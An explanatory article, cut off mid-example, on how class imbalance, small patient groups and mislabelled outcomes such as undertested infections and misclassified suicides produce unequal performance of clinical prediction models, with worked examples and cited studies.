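# Class imbalance and unequal performance across patient groups in clinical prediction models

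## What are class imbalance and performance gaps between patient groups?

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a later outcome, such as death during a hospital stay or a suicide attempt. Health systems use these probabilities to decide who gets extra attention. By 2021, the Veterans Health Administration, HealthPartners and several regions of Kaiser Permanente, all large US care providers, were using suicide prediction models to guide care (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021).

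Most outcomes that clinicians want to predict are rare, so the data used to train a model contain many patients without the outcome and few with it. This is called class imbalance. A model can also perform well across all patients combined but poorly for some groups, which is called a performance gap between patient groups. For example, it may identify most of the older patients who will die but few of the younger ones. Researchers disagree about how much class imbalance contributes to these gaps.

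### From a health record to a predicted risk

An electronic health record is a hospital or clinic's file on a patient's care. Staff write it to treat patients and bill for the treatment, and researchers use it later. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes one hospital's intensive care records, which contain demographic details, billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, laboratory results, medication orders, roughly hourly vital signs, free-text notes and imaging reports. The average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements.

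Building a model from such records involves a series of choices. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. They first chose the cohort, the set of patients to study, which consisted of 212,140 adults whose stay at Stanford's hospitals spanned at least two calendar dates. They randomly selected one admission for each person.

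Pfohl and colleagues took the predictors, the facts that go into the model, only from what the record held before the admission date, because a model that runs at admission has no data from after that date. Most predictors are yes-or-no entries for whether a given diagnosis code, drug order or laboratory test appeared in the month before admission, in the rest of the preceding year, or at any time before. The predictors also include age, sex, race and ethnicity. The outcome label, also yes or no, marks whether the patient died before discharge.

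The researchers then split the cohort into three sets. They trained the model on the training set (62.5% of patients), using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predicted risks fit the labels as closely as possible on average across all training patients. They used a validation set (12.5%) to choose between versions of the model. They kept the test set (25%) out of training altogether, so performance on it estimates performance on new patients. A model trained this standard way, on all patients together, is called a pooled model.

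The model returns a predicted risk between 0 and 1 for each new patient. The clinic picks a decision threshold, and the model flags every patient at or above it for an action such as a phone call or a referral. The choice of threshold is a judgement about harm. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that a clinic that treats everyone with a risk of 0.1 or more accepts up to nine needless treatments for each patient who needed one.

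### Four sources of data

Much of the research on this subject uses the same few collections of patient records. One of them, MIMIC-III, covers 38,597 adults in intensive care at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. It is free to researchers who complete a course and sign a data use agreement. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which teams can compare models. One task is to predict death in hospital from 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, over the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay.

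The eICU database has a wider sample, with more than 200,000 intensive care admissions across the United States (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke seizures* reports that the database covers 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

STARR, the source of the cohort above, is Stanford's data warehouse. It covers ordinary wards and outpatient clinics as well as intensive care. Pfohl and colleagues used a version with about three million patients, and *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (2024) describes a newer one with around four million.

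SEER, by contrast, is a cancer registry run by the National Cancer Institute, which says it collects every cancer case in 22 areas that hold about 48% of the US population. Registry staff compile the entries from hospital records, pathology reports and death certificates (*Impact of socioeconomic status on cancer incidence and stage at diagnosis*). SEER therefore has tumour characteristics, first treatment and survival, but no bedside measurements.

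### Events and event rates

An event is an occurrence of the outcome that the model predicts, and the event rate is the share of patients or visits with an event. Event rates vary widely between tasks. The figures below for MIMIC-III and SEER come from the training data in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022). The figures for suicide come from *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023), which covers visits in seven US health systems.

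| Data | Event | Event rate | Non-events per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III benchmark | Death in hospital | 13.5% of intensive care stays | about 6 |
| SEER, breast cancer | Death within five years of diagnosis | 12.7% of patients | about 7 |
| STARR | Death in hospital | about 2.1% of patients | about 46 |
| Seven health systems | Suicide attempt within 90 days | 0.65% of mental health specialty visits | about 150 |
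| Seven health systems | Suicide death within 90 days | 0.023% of mental health specialty visits | about 4,300 |

All five tasks are imbalanced, but a method that works with six non-events per event may fail with four thousand. The event rate also depends on the cohort. Hospital mortality is 11.5% in all of MIMIC-III. It is two percentage points higher in the benchmark, which leaves out intensive care stays shorter than 48 hours, among other exclusions. In the suicide data, each visit is counted separately, so one death can count as several events if the person had several visits in the 90 days before it.

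The number of events in a patient group can matter as much as the rate. A patient group is a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic such as age band, sex, race or insurance type. In the Stanford cohort, Black and white patients died in hospital at almost the same rate, 1.99% and 2.01%. But the cohort has 8,189 Black patients and 111,452 white patients, so there were roughly 160 deaths among Black patients and 2,240 among white patients. After the split, about 100 deaths of Black patients are available for training the model and about 40 for testing it. Adults under 30 also had few deaths, about 170, but because of a low death rate. There are three times as many of them as Black patients, but only 0.69% died.

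### Counting right and wrong flags

Once a threshold is set, each patient in the test set falls into one of four cells.

| | Model flags the patient | Model does not flag the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient has the event** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed event |
| **Patient does not have the event** | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Four common measures are ratios of these counts:

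- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly.
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. Another name for it is recall.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the event whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who have the event. Another name for it is positive predictive value.

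Suppose that 10,000 patients enter a hospital and 200 of them (2%) die there. A model that flags nobody as likely to die is right about all 9,800 survivors and wrong about all 200 deaths, so its accuracy is 98% and its sensitivity is zero. A second model flags 500 patients, of whom 100 die. It catches half of the deaths, and one flag in five is correct. Its accuracy is only 95%, because its 400 false alarms outnumber the 100 deaths it catches, so choosing by accuracy would favor the model that flags nobody.

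Tested models show a milder form of the same problem. Afrose and colleagues ran a standard neural network on the MIMIC-III benchmark. Its accuracy was 0.85, but it recognised only 60.9% of the deaths, compared with 87.6% of the survivors.

Raising the threshold for flagging a visit reduces false alarms but misses more cases. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* reports figures for a model that predicted suicide attempts at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, sensitivity was 41.3% and precision was 6.4%, so about 94 of every 100 flagged visits were not followed by an attempt. Clinicians would have had to handle a median of 162 flagged visits each weekday. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the median fell to 14.

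### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates, and it can be assessed before anyone sets a threshold. If a model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 100 patients, it is well calibrated for them if about ten die and overstates their risk if four die. Shortreed and colleagues checked the calibration of models that predict suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health specialty visit. Among the 1% of visits with the highest scores, their simplest model predicted an average risk of 14.9%, while the observed rate was 10.4%. Its predictions were much closer to the observed rates for visits with lower scores.

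The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no better than chance. For example, suppose a model predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.08 for two patients who died, and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 for three who survived. The patient who died has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

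Halving all five predicted risks leaves the AUROC at 0.83 because the patients' order doesn't change. But it does change the calibration and which patients are flagged. With a threshold of 0.2, the model originally flagged one of the two patients who died, but now it flags neither. If a model understated risk in this way for only one patient group, it would miss more of that group's events, even though it would still rank patients within the group as well as before.

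### What counts as a performance gap

A performance gap is a difference between patient groups in some measure of performance, and it means little unless the measure is named. In the earlier example, a model flags 500 of 10,000 patients. Suppose 8,000 of those 10,000 patients belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, and 2% of each group die. The model flags 440 patients in A, of whom 88 die, and 60 in B, of whom 12 die.

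| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 55% | 30% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Specificity | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 96.2% |

Sensitivity is much lower in group B than in group A, but precision is the same in both groups and accuracy is higher in group B. The overall sensitivity of 50% obscures the gap in sensitivity because it mostly reflects group A, where four in five deaths occur.

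In published results, the size of the gap also depends on the metric. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model of hospital death on MIMIC-III and found an AUROC of 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, was 0.62 for white patients and 0.45 for Black patients, though the lower death rate among Black patients may explain some of that difference. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, specificity differed little between Black and white patients, but sensitivity and precision differed more, and in some cases both were zero for Black patients. One setting had only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so a sensitivity of zero there could mean that the model missed one person.

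These differences matter because a model's flags affect the care patients receive. When a model misses an event, the patient may go without a call or closer monitoring. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues give the example of women with ovarian tumours, whose predicted risk of cancer can guide whether they have surgery and whether a specialist performs it. A prediction that is too low may keep a woman with cancer from the specialist, and one that is too high may send a woman with a benign tumour to a cancer centre for surgery. Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale by weighing true positives against false positives. If sensitivity is lower in one patient group, patients in that group who have the event are more likely to miss out on care.

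### What researchers dispute

Researchers disagree about whether imbalance causes the gaps. Afrose and colleagues call it a major cause of biased predictions, by which they mean a shortage both of events and of patients from some groups. Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, also assume that skewed data can bias a model towards the common outcome. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that class imbalance is not a problem in itself. They say that a model that flags nobody looks good only when judged by accuracy, and that a model that flags too few patients at a threshold of 0.5 needs a lower threshold. However, they measured performance across all patients together, so their experiments do not show whether a group with few events gets worse predictions. Group size alone also does not explain the results of Roller and colleagues,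 whose model did worse for Black patients (9% of the data) than for Asian patients (2%).

Studies disagree just as much on whether rebalancing the training data, so that events or small groups make up a larger share of it, narrows the gaps. Afrose and colleagues duplicated events from one patient group at a time and report that sensitivity to the rarer outcome rose by up to 38.0% in underrepresented groups. Pfohl and colleagues balanced the groups during training, tried several other methods, and found that with few exceptions nothing beat the pooled model for any group. Afrose and colleagues emphasized sensitivity, which rises whenever a model flags enough extra patients, whereas Pfohl and colleagues compared AUROC, calibration and the average error of the predicted risks.

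## Why does a rare outcome make a model miss patients?

Researchers use "imbalance" to mean a low event rate, few events in the training data, or few patients in a patient group. These problems often occur together, but each affects a model differently.

*Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes data with many events but a very low event rate. The data include 24,133 suicide attempts within 90 days of nearly 20 million visits across seven health systems, or about one for every 830 visits. One simulation by van den Goorbergh and colleagues had a higher event rate, 1%, but its training set of 2,500 patients contained only about 25 events. A patient group can also be small even when the outcome is common. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) studied 20,413 intensive care patients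 from MIMIC-III. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, occurred in 17% of them, but only 508 of the patients were Asian.

The rest of this section uses an invented training set of 10,000 patients. The larger group has 9,000 patients and an event rate of 2%, so it has 180 events. The smaller group has 1,000 patients and an event rate of 1%, so it has 10 events. Its rate may be lower because its members are healthier or because clinicians record fewer of their events. The smaller group makes up 10% of the patients but only about 5% of the events.

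### Why low predicted risks are correct

The measure of error that training minimises on average is called the loss. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is the log loss. If p is the predicted risk, and y is 1 for a patient with the event and 0 for a patient without it, then:

log loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If a model predicts a risk of p, a patient who has the event adds −ln(p) to the log loss, which is large when p is low, and a patient who doesn't have the event adds −ln(1 − p), which is large when p is high.

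Now take many patients whose records look the same to the model, and suppose that a share q of them have the event. If the model gives them all the risk p, their average loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The average loss is therefore lowest when p equals q. With a true risk of 2%, it comes to:

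| Predicted risk | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.139 |
| 2% | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.149 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

Other loss functions share this property with the log loss. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin, 2021) describes a family of loss functions, including squared error, whose expected value is lowest at the true average.

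A good model of a rare event gives most patients a low risk. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags only patients who are more likely than not to have the event. If the event rate is 2%, a patient needs a predicted risk 25 times the average to be flagged, and many outcomes are too hard to predict for any patient's predicted risk to get that high. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a 1% event rate, the median sensitivity at this threshold was 0% and the median specificity was 100%, even though the simulated predictors were informative enough for an AUROC of about 0.75.

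The same thing happened, less severely, in their real data on ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the models detected only 29% to 31% of the cancers, although the predicted risks were well calibrated. The threshold could be lowered to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, or that data could be rebalanced. Either change raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% but lowered specificity from 96% to between 74% and 78%.

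The model misses these patients because the threshold is too high. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed event, which is seldom true when the event is a death and the response to a flag is a phone call. Lowering the threshold helps only if the model ranks patients well by risk, and that depends on how much it could learn from the events in its training data.

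### What a shortage of events does

Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when events (cases where the outcome occurs) are rare, the error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of events. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many events, and adding more patients without the event does little.

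In the invented training set, the larger group has 18 times as many events as the smaller one. If the predictors behaved alike in both groups, the coefficients of a model fitted only to the smaller group would have standard errors about √18, or 4.2, times as large as those of a model fitted only to the larger group. Even the event rate is uncertain in the smaller group, where 10 events in 1,000 patients are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The larger group's 180 events in 9,000 patients give a narrower range, from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

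A model with many predictors and few events also overfits, meaning that it learns chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new patients. Its predictions become too extreme, which means too high for patients who happen to resemble the few with events and too low for others. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found this in ordinary logistic regression, and it was worse with fewer events and more predictors. In their hardest case, they had 24 predictors and had discarded patients until about 25 with the event and 25 without it remained. The regression often failed to converge, because some combination of predictors perfectly separated patients with the event from those without it, which made the best-fitting coefficients infinite.

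Riley and colleagues calculate minimum sample sizes to address such concerns. They find that developing a kidney injury model with nine predictors requires at least 511 patients, including 89 with the event. That's enough to estimate the overall risk and limit overfitting, but individual predictions remain imprecise. A patient whose true risk is 20% would typically have a 95% uncertainty interval from about 10% to 40%. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) propose expressing this uncertainty as the number of similar patients on which a prediction is effectively based. That number may be very small for someone with an unusual combination of characteristics, even in a large data set.

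One remedy for overfitting is a penalty on large coefficients. The suicide models mentioned above used LASSO, which minimises

average log loss + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

where the βs are the coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. LASSO drops a predictor altogether unless it reduces the average loss faster than it adds to the penalty. For a yes-or-no predictor, take the number of events among the patients who have it, subtract the number that the model predicts without it, and divide by the number of patients in the whole training set. The predictor stays only if the size of the result exceeds λ.

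Suppose a diagnosis matters only in the smaller group, where 100 patients have it. The model predicts one event among them, but four occur. The excess of three, divided by all 10,000 patients, is 0.0003. Another diagnosis matters only in the larger group, where 900 patients have it. The model predicts 18 events among them, but 72 occur, and the excess of 54 divided by 10,000 is 0.0054. With either diagnosis, events are four times as frequent as predicted, but for any λ between 0.0003 and 0.0054, LASSO keeps the larger group's predictor and drops the smaller group's. Software usually rescales predictors first, which reduces the difference between the two values from 18-fold to about sixfold.

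This is one way that training a model for average performance can favour the largest group. Yates Coley, who studies suicide prediction at Kaiser Permanente Washington, made the general point to Medical Xpress (2021) that current methods maximise performance across the whole population, and that accuracy for white patients, the largest group, outweighs performance for smaller groups. But the penalty also protects the smaller group, because an excess of three events could easily be chance, and a model that kept every such predictor would overfit most in the groups with the fewest events.

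### Matching the overall event rate and a group's event rate

A model can also be wrong about a group on average, even with plenty of events. Logistic regression without a penalty makes it easy to see why. As Wang's equations show, the fitted coefficients satisfy one condition for each term in the model:

sum over all training patients of (y − p) × (value of the term) = 0

The intercept has the value 1 for everyone, so its condition requires the predicted risks to add up to the observed number of events. If the model also has a term that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the predicted and observed totals match within that group too. Without such a term, the group's totals may not match. Wüthrich (2026) points out in *The Balance Property* that the overall match doesn't depend on how the data arose, so it holds even for a badly specified model. However, it is guaranteed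 only in the training data and may not hold for new patients.

The invented training set has 190 events among 10,000 patients, an overall rate of 1.9%. If the model has no term for the group and the other predictors carry no information about group membership, it predicts an average risk of 1.9% in both groups. It therefore predicts 19 events in the smaller group, where 10 occurred, and 171 in the larger group, where 180 occurred. The predicted total is correct, but the model overstates the smaller group's risk by 90%.

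The model can also underestimate risk in the smaller group. If that group's event rate were 4%, it would have 40 events and the overall rate would be 2.2%. The model would then predict only 22 events in the smaller group and would tend to miss more of its events at any fixed threshold. In practice, other predictors, such as diagnoses and age, usually account for some of the difference between groups, so the error is smaller.

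A penalty weakens the match between predicted and observed events. Charpentier and colleagues note that LASSO and similar methods give up balance to try to make results more stable. If the penalty applies to the group term but not to the intercept, the predicted total still matches the observed total overall, but not within the group. With λ = 0.0005 and the original event rates, LASSO would predict 15 events in the smaller group, between the 19 predicted by a model without the group term and the 10 that occurred. With λ above 0.0009, LASSO would drop the term.

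Adding a term for the group makes predictions for that group less certain when it is small. Riley and colleagues calculated how uncertain the predictions of their kidney injury model would be with and without terms for ethnicity. Without them, and with 511 patients, the average 95% interval was 17 percentage points wide for both white and Asian patients. With them, and with 795 patients, it was 13 points wide for white patients and 35 for Asian patients, of whom there would be only about 20. The model without ethnicity may still be less accurate for one group despite the equal widths, because the calculation assumes that the model has the right form and so leaves out the systematic error from omitting a term that matters. A group term also corrects only the average risk. If a predictor has a different effect in the smaller group, the model needs a further term for that difference, which has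 to be estimated from the same few events.

### Neural networks and tree ensembles

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of records and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss on that batch. In the invented training set, a random batch of 256 records has about a 77% chance of containing no event from the smaller group (0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77) and about a 1% chance of containing none from the larger group. Google's machine learning course warns in *Datasets* that a model may not train properly if its batches contain too few examples of the rarer outcome.

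Over a full pass through the data, the network still sees all ten of the smaller group's events, but it sees them infrequently and the signal they give is noisy. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) studied how a rare outcome affects such training in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. In one experiment, with 60 common cases for every rare one, the network soon recognised all the common cases and none of the rare ones. The common cases dominated each step, and the network began to learn the rare ones only after it had little left to gain from the common ones. Giving both outcomes equal influence on each step removed the initial drop in accuracy on the rare cases when each step used all the data. This was not enough with small batches, where the few rare cases also give a less reliable direction for the step.

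Some of that initial drop is expected from the log loss argument. A network that starts by giving everyone a risk of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every case. If it moves everyone to the true event rate of 1 in 61, the loss on each rare case rises to 4.1, but the average over all cases falls to 0.08. The network now flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5, but its predictions are the best it can make until it learns to tell patients apart. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks pass through such a stage, giving the same answer for every input, and connects it to their early failure on rarer classes.

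The stage becomes a lasting problem if training ends too soon. Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when the average loss on the validation set stops improving. They choose between versions of a model by the same average. If 12.5% of the invented patients went into a validation set, it would contain about 22 events from the larger group and one from the smaller. Even across all 10,000 patients, the smaller group would account for only about 6% of the average log loss if the model predicted each group's own event rate. A version with a 10% higher loss for the smaller group would be chosen if its loss for the larger group was 0.7% lower.

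Early stopping also removes the guarantee that predicted and observed totals match. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) calls this bias well known and corrects it by rescaling the predictions to the observed average. Rescaling corrects the total but doesn't make predictions match outcomes within each group. Charpentier and colleagues report that neural networks and boosted trees generally predict too few insurance claims in total, even in the training data. This evidence comes from insurance, so the size of the bias could be quite different in a hospital model.

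Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. A single tree splits patients by one predictor after another and typically predicts, for each final set, the share who had the event. Unlike logistic regression, it can find an effect that exists only in the smaller group without anyone specifying a term for it, but only if there are enough events. If each final set must have at least 100 patients, a set of 100 from the smaller group would contain one event on average, too few to show whether a split is useful. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the patients, drawn with replacement, so a typical tree's sample includes only six or seven of the group's ten events. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, most of which are in the larger group.

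A shortage of events therefore limits more flexible models too, and they may perform little better than simpler ones even when events are plentiful. Shortreed and colleagues compared random forests, neural networks and combinations of models with logistic regression on 25.8 million mental health visits. The best combinations used 1,500 predictors and improved the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.020 over a regression with 100 predictors. The results were similar across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex.

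### Is imbalance a problem in itself?

Many machine learning researchers treat imbalance as a cause of error, and Francazi and colleagues propose a mechanism. In a widely used review quoted by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, He and Garcia say that classifiers often get close to 100% of the common class right but only 0% to 10% of the rare one. Brima and Atemkeng tested six types of model on seven emergency and intensive care tasks and found that TabNet, a neural network for tables of data, deteriorated most as imbalance grew. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class and averages the results. This score depends on the class the model assigns to each patient, so it can fall even when the predicted probabilities are good, if the rule for turning them into classes is poor.

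Van den Goorbergh and colleagues rely on this distinction between estimating probabilities and choosing a threshold when they argue that imbalance is not a problem in itself. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations in which machine learning models trained without rebalancing were calibrated at least as well as those trained with it. Studies of rebalancing methods rarely check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 experimental studies of SMOTE, a popular method that creates synthetic events, and found that none reported a measure of it.

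For logistic regression, at least, the statisticians have the better argument about low event rates. Low predictions are correct when the outcome is rare, and lowering the threshold recovers the sensitivity. Their argument is less complete for neural networks, where imbalance can slow learning as well as lower the predictions. They also tested no event rate below 1%, and the rate of suicide deaths after mental health specialty visits is about one-fortieth of that. There is little dispute that having too few events is a problem. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues object to discarding patients because smaller samples make overfitting worse.

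It is harder to tell whether a shortage of patients explains a model's poor performance in a particular group. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, say that a model's performance for a group is limited when it has fewer samples from that group. Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, examined this with three language models that predicted diagnosis codes from hospital discharge summaries. One of them, GatorTron, had an F1 score of 63% for patients aged 90 or over, who made up 3% of the data, and 44% for patients aged 18 to 29, who made up 7%. Its AUROC was slightly lower for the oldest patients (0.93) than for the youngest (0.95), so the F1 scores may partly reflect how common the codes are at each age. Jones and colleagues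 conclude that imbalance does affect performance, but that a group's similarity to the majority may matter more. A model can use what it learns from the majority's events to make predictions for a small group with similar illnesses, but it has to rely on the group's own events when the patterns of illness differ.

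## Why do outcome rates differ between patient groups, and what follows?

In the invented training set above, the smaller group may have half the recorded event rate of the larger one because its members are healthier or because clinicians missed half of their events. The model is trained on recorded outcomes, so it learns the same low risk either way. That risk is correct if the members are healthier, but it is about half what it should be if clinicians missed events, and testing the model on the same kind of records will not reveal the error.

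Event rates can differ because the event happens more often in one group, the groups reach the hospital at different stages of illness, clinicians test or diagnose them differently, or the outcome records contain errors. Several of these causes usually apply at once.

### How often the event happens

Age gives the clearest example. Among the Stanford admissions in STARR, 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, compared with 1.79% of those aged 45 to 55, 2.91% of those aged 65 to 75, and 4.08% of those aged 75 to 90. Hospitals rarely misrecord whether a patient died there, so recording errors can't explain a nearly sixfold difference. A good model should therefore predict higher risks for older patients.

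These rates cover only patients admitted to the hospital. Patients aged 30 to 45 died slightly less often (0.61%) than those aged 18 to 30, although death rates among adults in general rise with age. One likely reason is that many women aged 30 to 45 were there to give birth.

### Who reaches the hospital, and how ill they are

Childbirth may also explain part of the difference between the sexes in the Stanford cohort, where 1.62% of women and 2.75% of men died in hospital. Pfohl and colleagues included adult inpatients and don't mention excluding maternity stays. In the US, about 20% of women's hospital stays in 2008 were for pregnancy and childbirth, according to AHRQ, the federal healthcare research agency. Very few of these patients die. Fink, Kilday and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Maternal Mortality and Severe Maternal Morbidity During Delivery-Related Hospitalizations*, found that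 deaths fell from 10.6 to 4.6 per 100,000 delivery stays between 2008 and 2021.

If maternity patients made up 20% of the women at Stanford and almost none of them died, the death rate among the other women would be about 2.03%. Maternity patients would then explain a little over a third of the gap in death rates between women and men. They would have to make up 41% of the women to explain all of it, so other differences in illness probably matter too.

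In intensive care, the sex difference can be reversed. *Association of gender with outcomes in critically ill patients* reports hospital mortality of 12.9% for 117,001 women and 11.8% for 144,254 men. Women also died slightly more often in the intensive care unit, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for age, severity of illness and other characteristics. *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes*, a nationwide cohort study, found higher crude mortality in men, who were more severely ill on admission. Among patients of the same age and severity, women had slightly higher odds of death. A sex difference measured in one cohort may therefore shrink or reverse in another with different patients.

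Admission decisions can also differ between groups. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency department visits at two US teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan. They matched each Black patient's visit to a white patient's visit by age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). In Boston, 37.7% of the white patients' visits and 35.0% of the Black patients' visits led to admission. If a hospital admits Black patients only when they are somewhat sicker than the white patients it admits, its Black inpatients will have a higher death rate than if it admitted both groups by the same standard. Patients who go home and die there don't count as in-hospital deaths.

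### Who gets a test or a diagnosis

In the same matched visits, white patients were more likely than Black patients to get a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Michigan, and more likely to get a metabolic panel. In Boston, clinicians ordered blood cultures, which can reveal a serious infection, at 10.3% of white patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. They ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, less often for white patients (17.2%) than for Black patients (19.3%).

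These differences can cause label errors because developers often define an outcome by a test result and count untested patients as not having it. If serious infections were equally common in both groups, and clinicians chose whom to culture without regard to who was infected, the recorded infection rate would be about 8% lower for Black patients. But clinicians test patients they suspect are infected, so the shortfall could be much smaller, and some of the extra tests on white patients may have been unnecessary. The study can't settle this because it doesn't record which untested patients were infected.

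An earlier simulation by Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, shows when unequal testing leads to unequal performance. They generated patients with known outcomes, labelled every untested patient who had the disease as healthy, trained models on these labels and evaluated them against the true outcomes. The gap in AUROC between the groups widened as testing fell in the higher-risk group, but it never exceeded 0.01 when the lower-risk group was undertested, even when almost all of that group's cases went unrecorded. Because the lower-risk group had fewer cases, most of its labels were still correct.

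The simulation also produced gaps when the signs of disease differed between the groups but the rule for testing didn't fully reflect this. That could happen if clinicians looked for men's typical heart attack symptoms in women. The small gaps for the undertested lower-risk group are less reassuring than they look, because Chang, Sjoding and Wiens measured only how well the models ranked patients, not whether the predicted risks were too low. They also made the disease perfectly predictable from the patients' characteristics, which real diseases are not.

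Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that affluent communities have inflated rates of breast and thyroid cancer because doctors there look for these cancers more often. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct even more screening to those same communities. Measuring devices can also skew diagnosis. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, cite reviews showing that pulse oximeters may overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so that clinicians overlook dangerously low levels.

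Recording can also affect which group a patient is assigned to. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) used an earlier cohort of 129,633 Stanford patients and found elevated mortality in a small group whose race was unknown, possibly because staff could not ask the sickest patients. The later Stanford cohort includes patients of unknown race in the "other" category, which has the highest death rate of the five race and ethnicity categories, at 2.94%.

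### Suicides recorded as something else

An outcome can also be mislabelled even after an official investigation. A US medical examiner or coroner needs strong evidence of intent, such as a note or a psychiatric history, to classify a death as suicide. Without it, the official may record an injury of undetermined intent. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* (Rockett, Wang and colleagues, 2010) examined 105,946 deaths between 2003 and 2005 that officials had classified as either suicide or undetermined. Among Black people, there were 33 undetermined deaths for every 100 recorded suicides, compared with 14 among white people.

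After adjusting for age, sex, education, documented psychiatric illness and method of injury, Rockett and colleagues found that the odds of potential suicide misclassification were 2.38 times as high for Black people who died as for white people (95% confidence interval 2.22 to 2.57), and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people. They counted every undetermined death as a potentially misclassified suicide, but some were accidents or homicides, and the share of true suicides among them may differ by race.

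The official suicide rates at the time were 13.5 per 100,000 for white people and 5.3 for Black people. Rockett and colleagues suggest that poorer data might explain much of this gap, but undetermined deaths alone cannot. Counting all of them as suicides would raise the rates to about 15.3 and 7.0, moving the Black rate from 39% of the white rate to 46%. Any further undercount would have to be in other categories, such as accidental poisonings. Evidence of intent seems to be scarcer for Black people. In a preliminary analysis of another data set, 31% of white people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people.

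A model trained on death certificates would treat each misclassified suicide as a non-event. If suicides were misclassified more often among Black patients, the model would understate their risk more than that of other patients.

### Unequal sensitivity from a correct model

A model's sensitivity can differ between groups even when every label is right and the model is perfectly calibrated. For example, a model might give each patient in two groups of 10,000 a risk of either 30% or 5%. In both groups, exactly 30% of the patients given the higher risk have the event, and exactly 5% of those given the lower risk do. Group A has 1,000 patients at the higher risk and group B has 200. The clinic uses a threshold of 20% for everyone.

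| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 30% risk, all flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Events among them | 300 | 60 |
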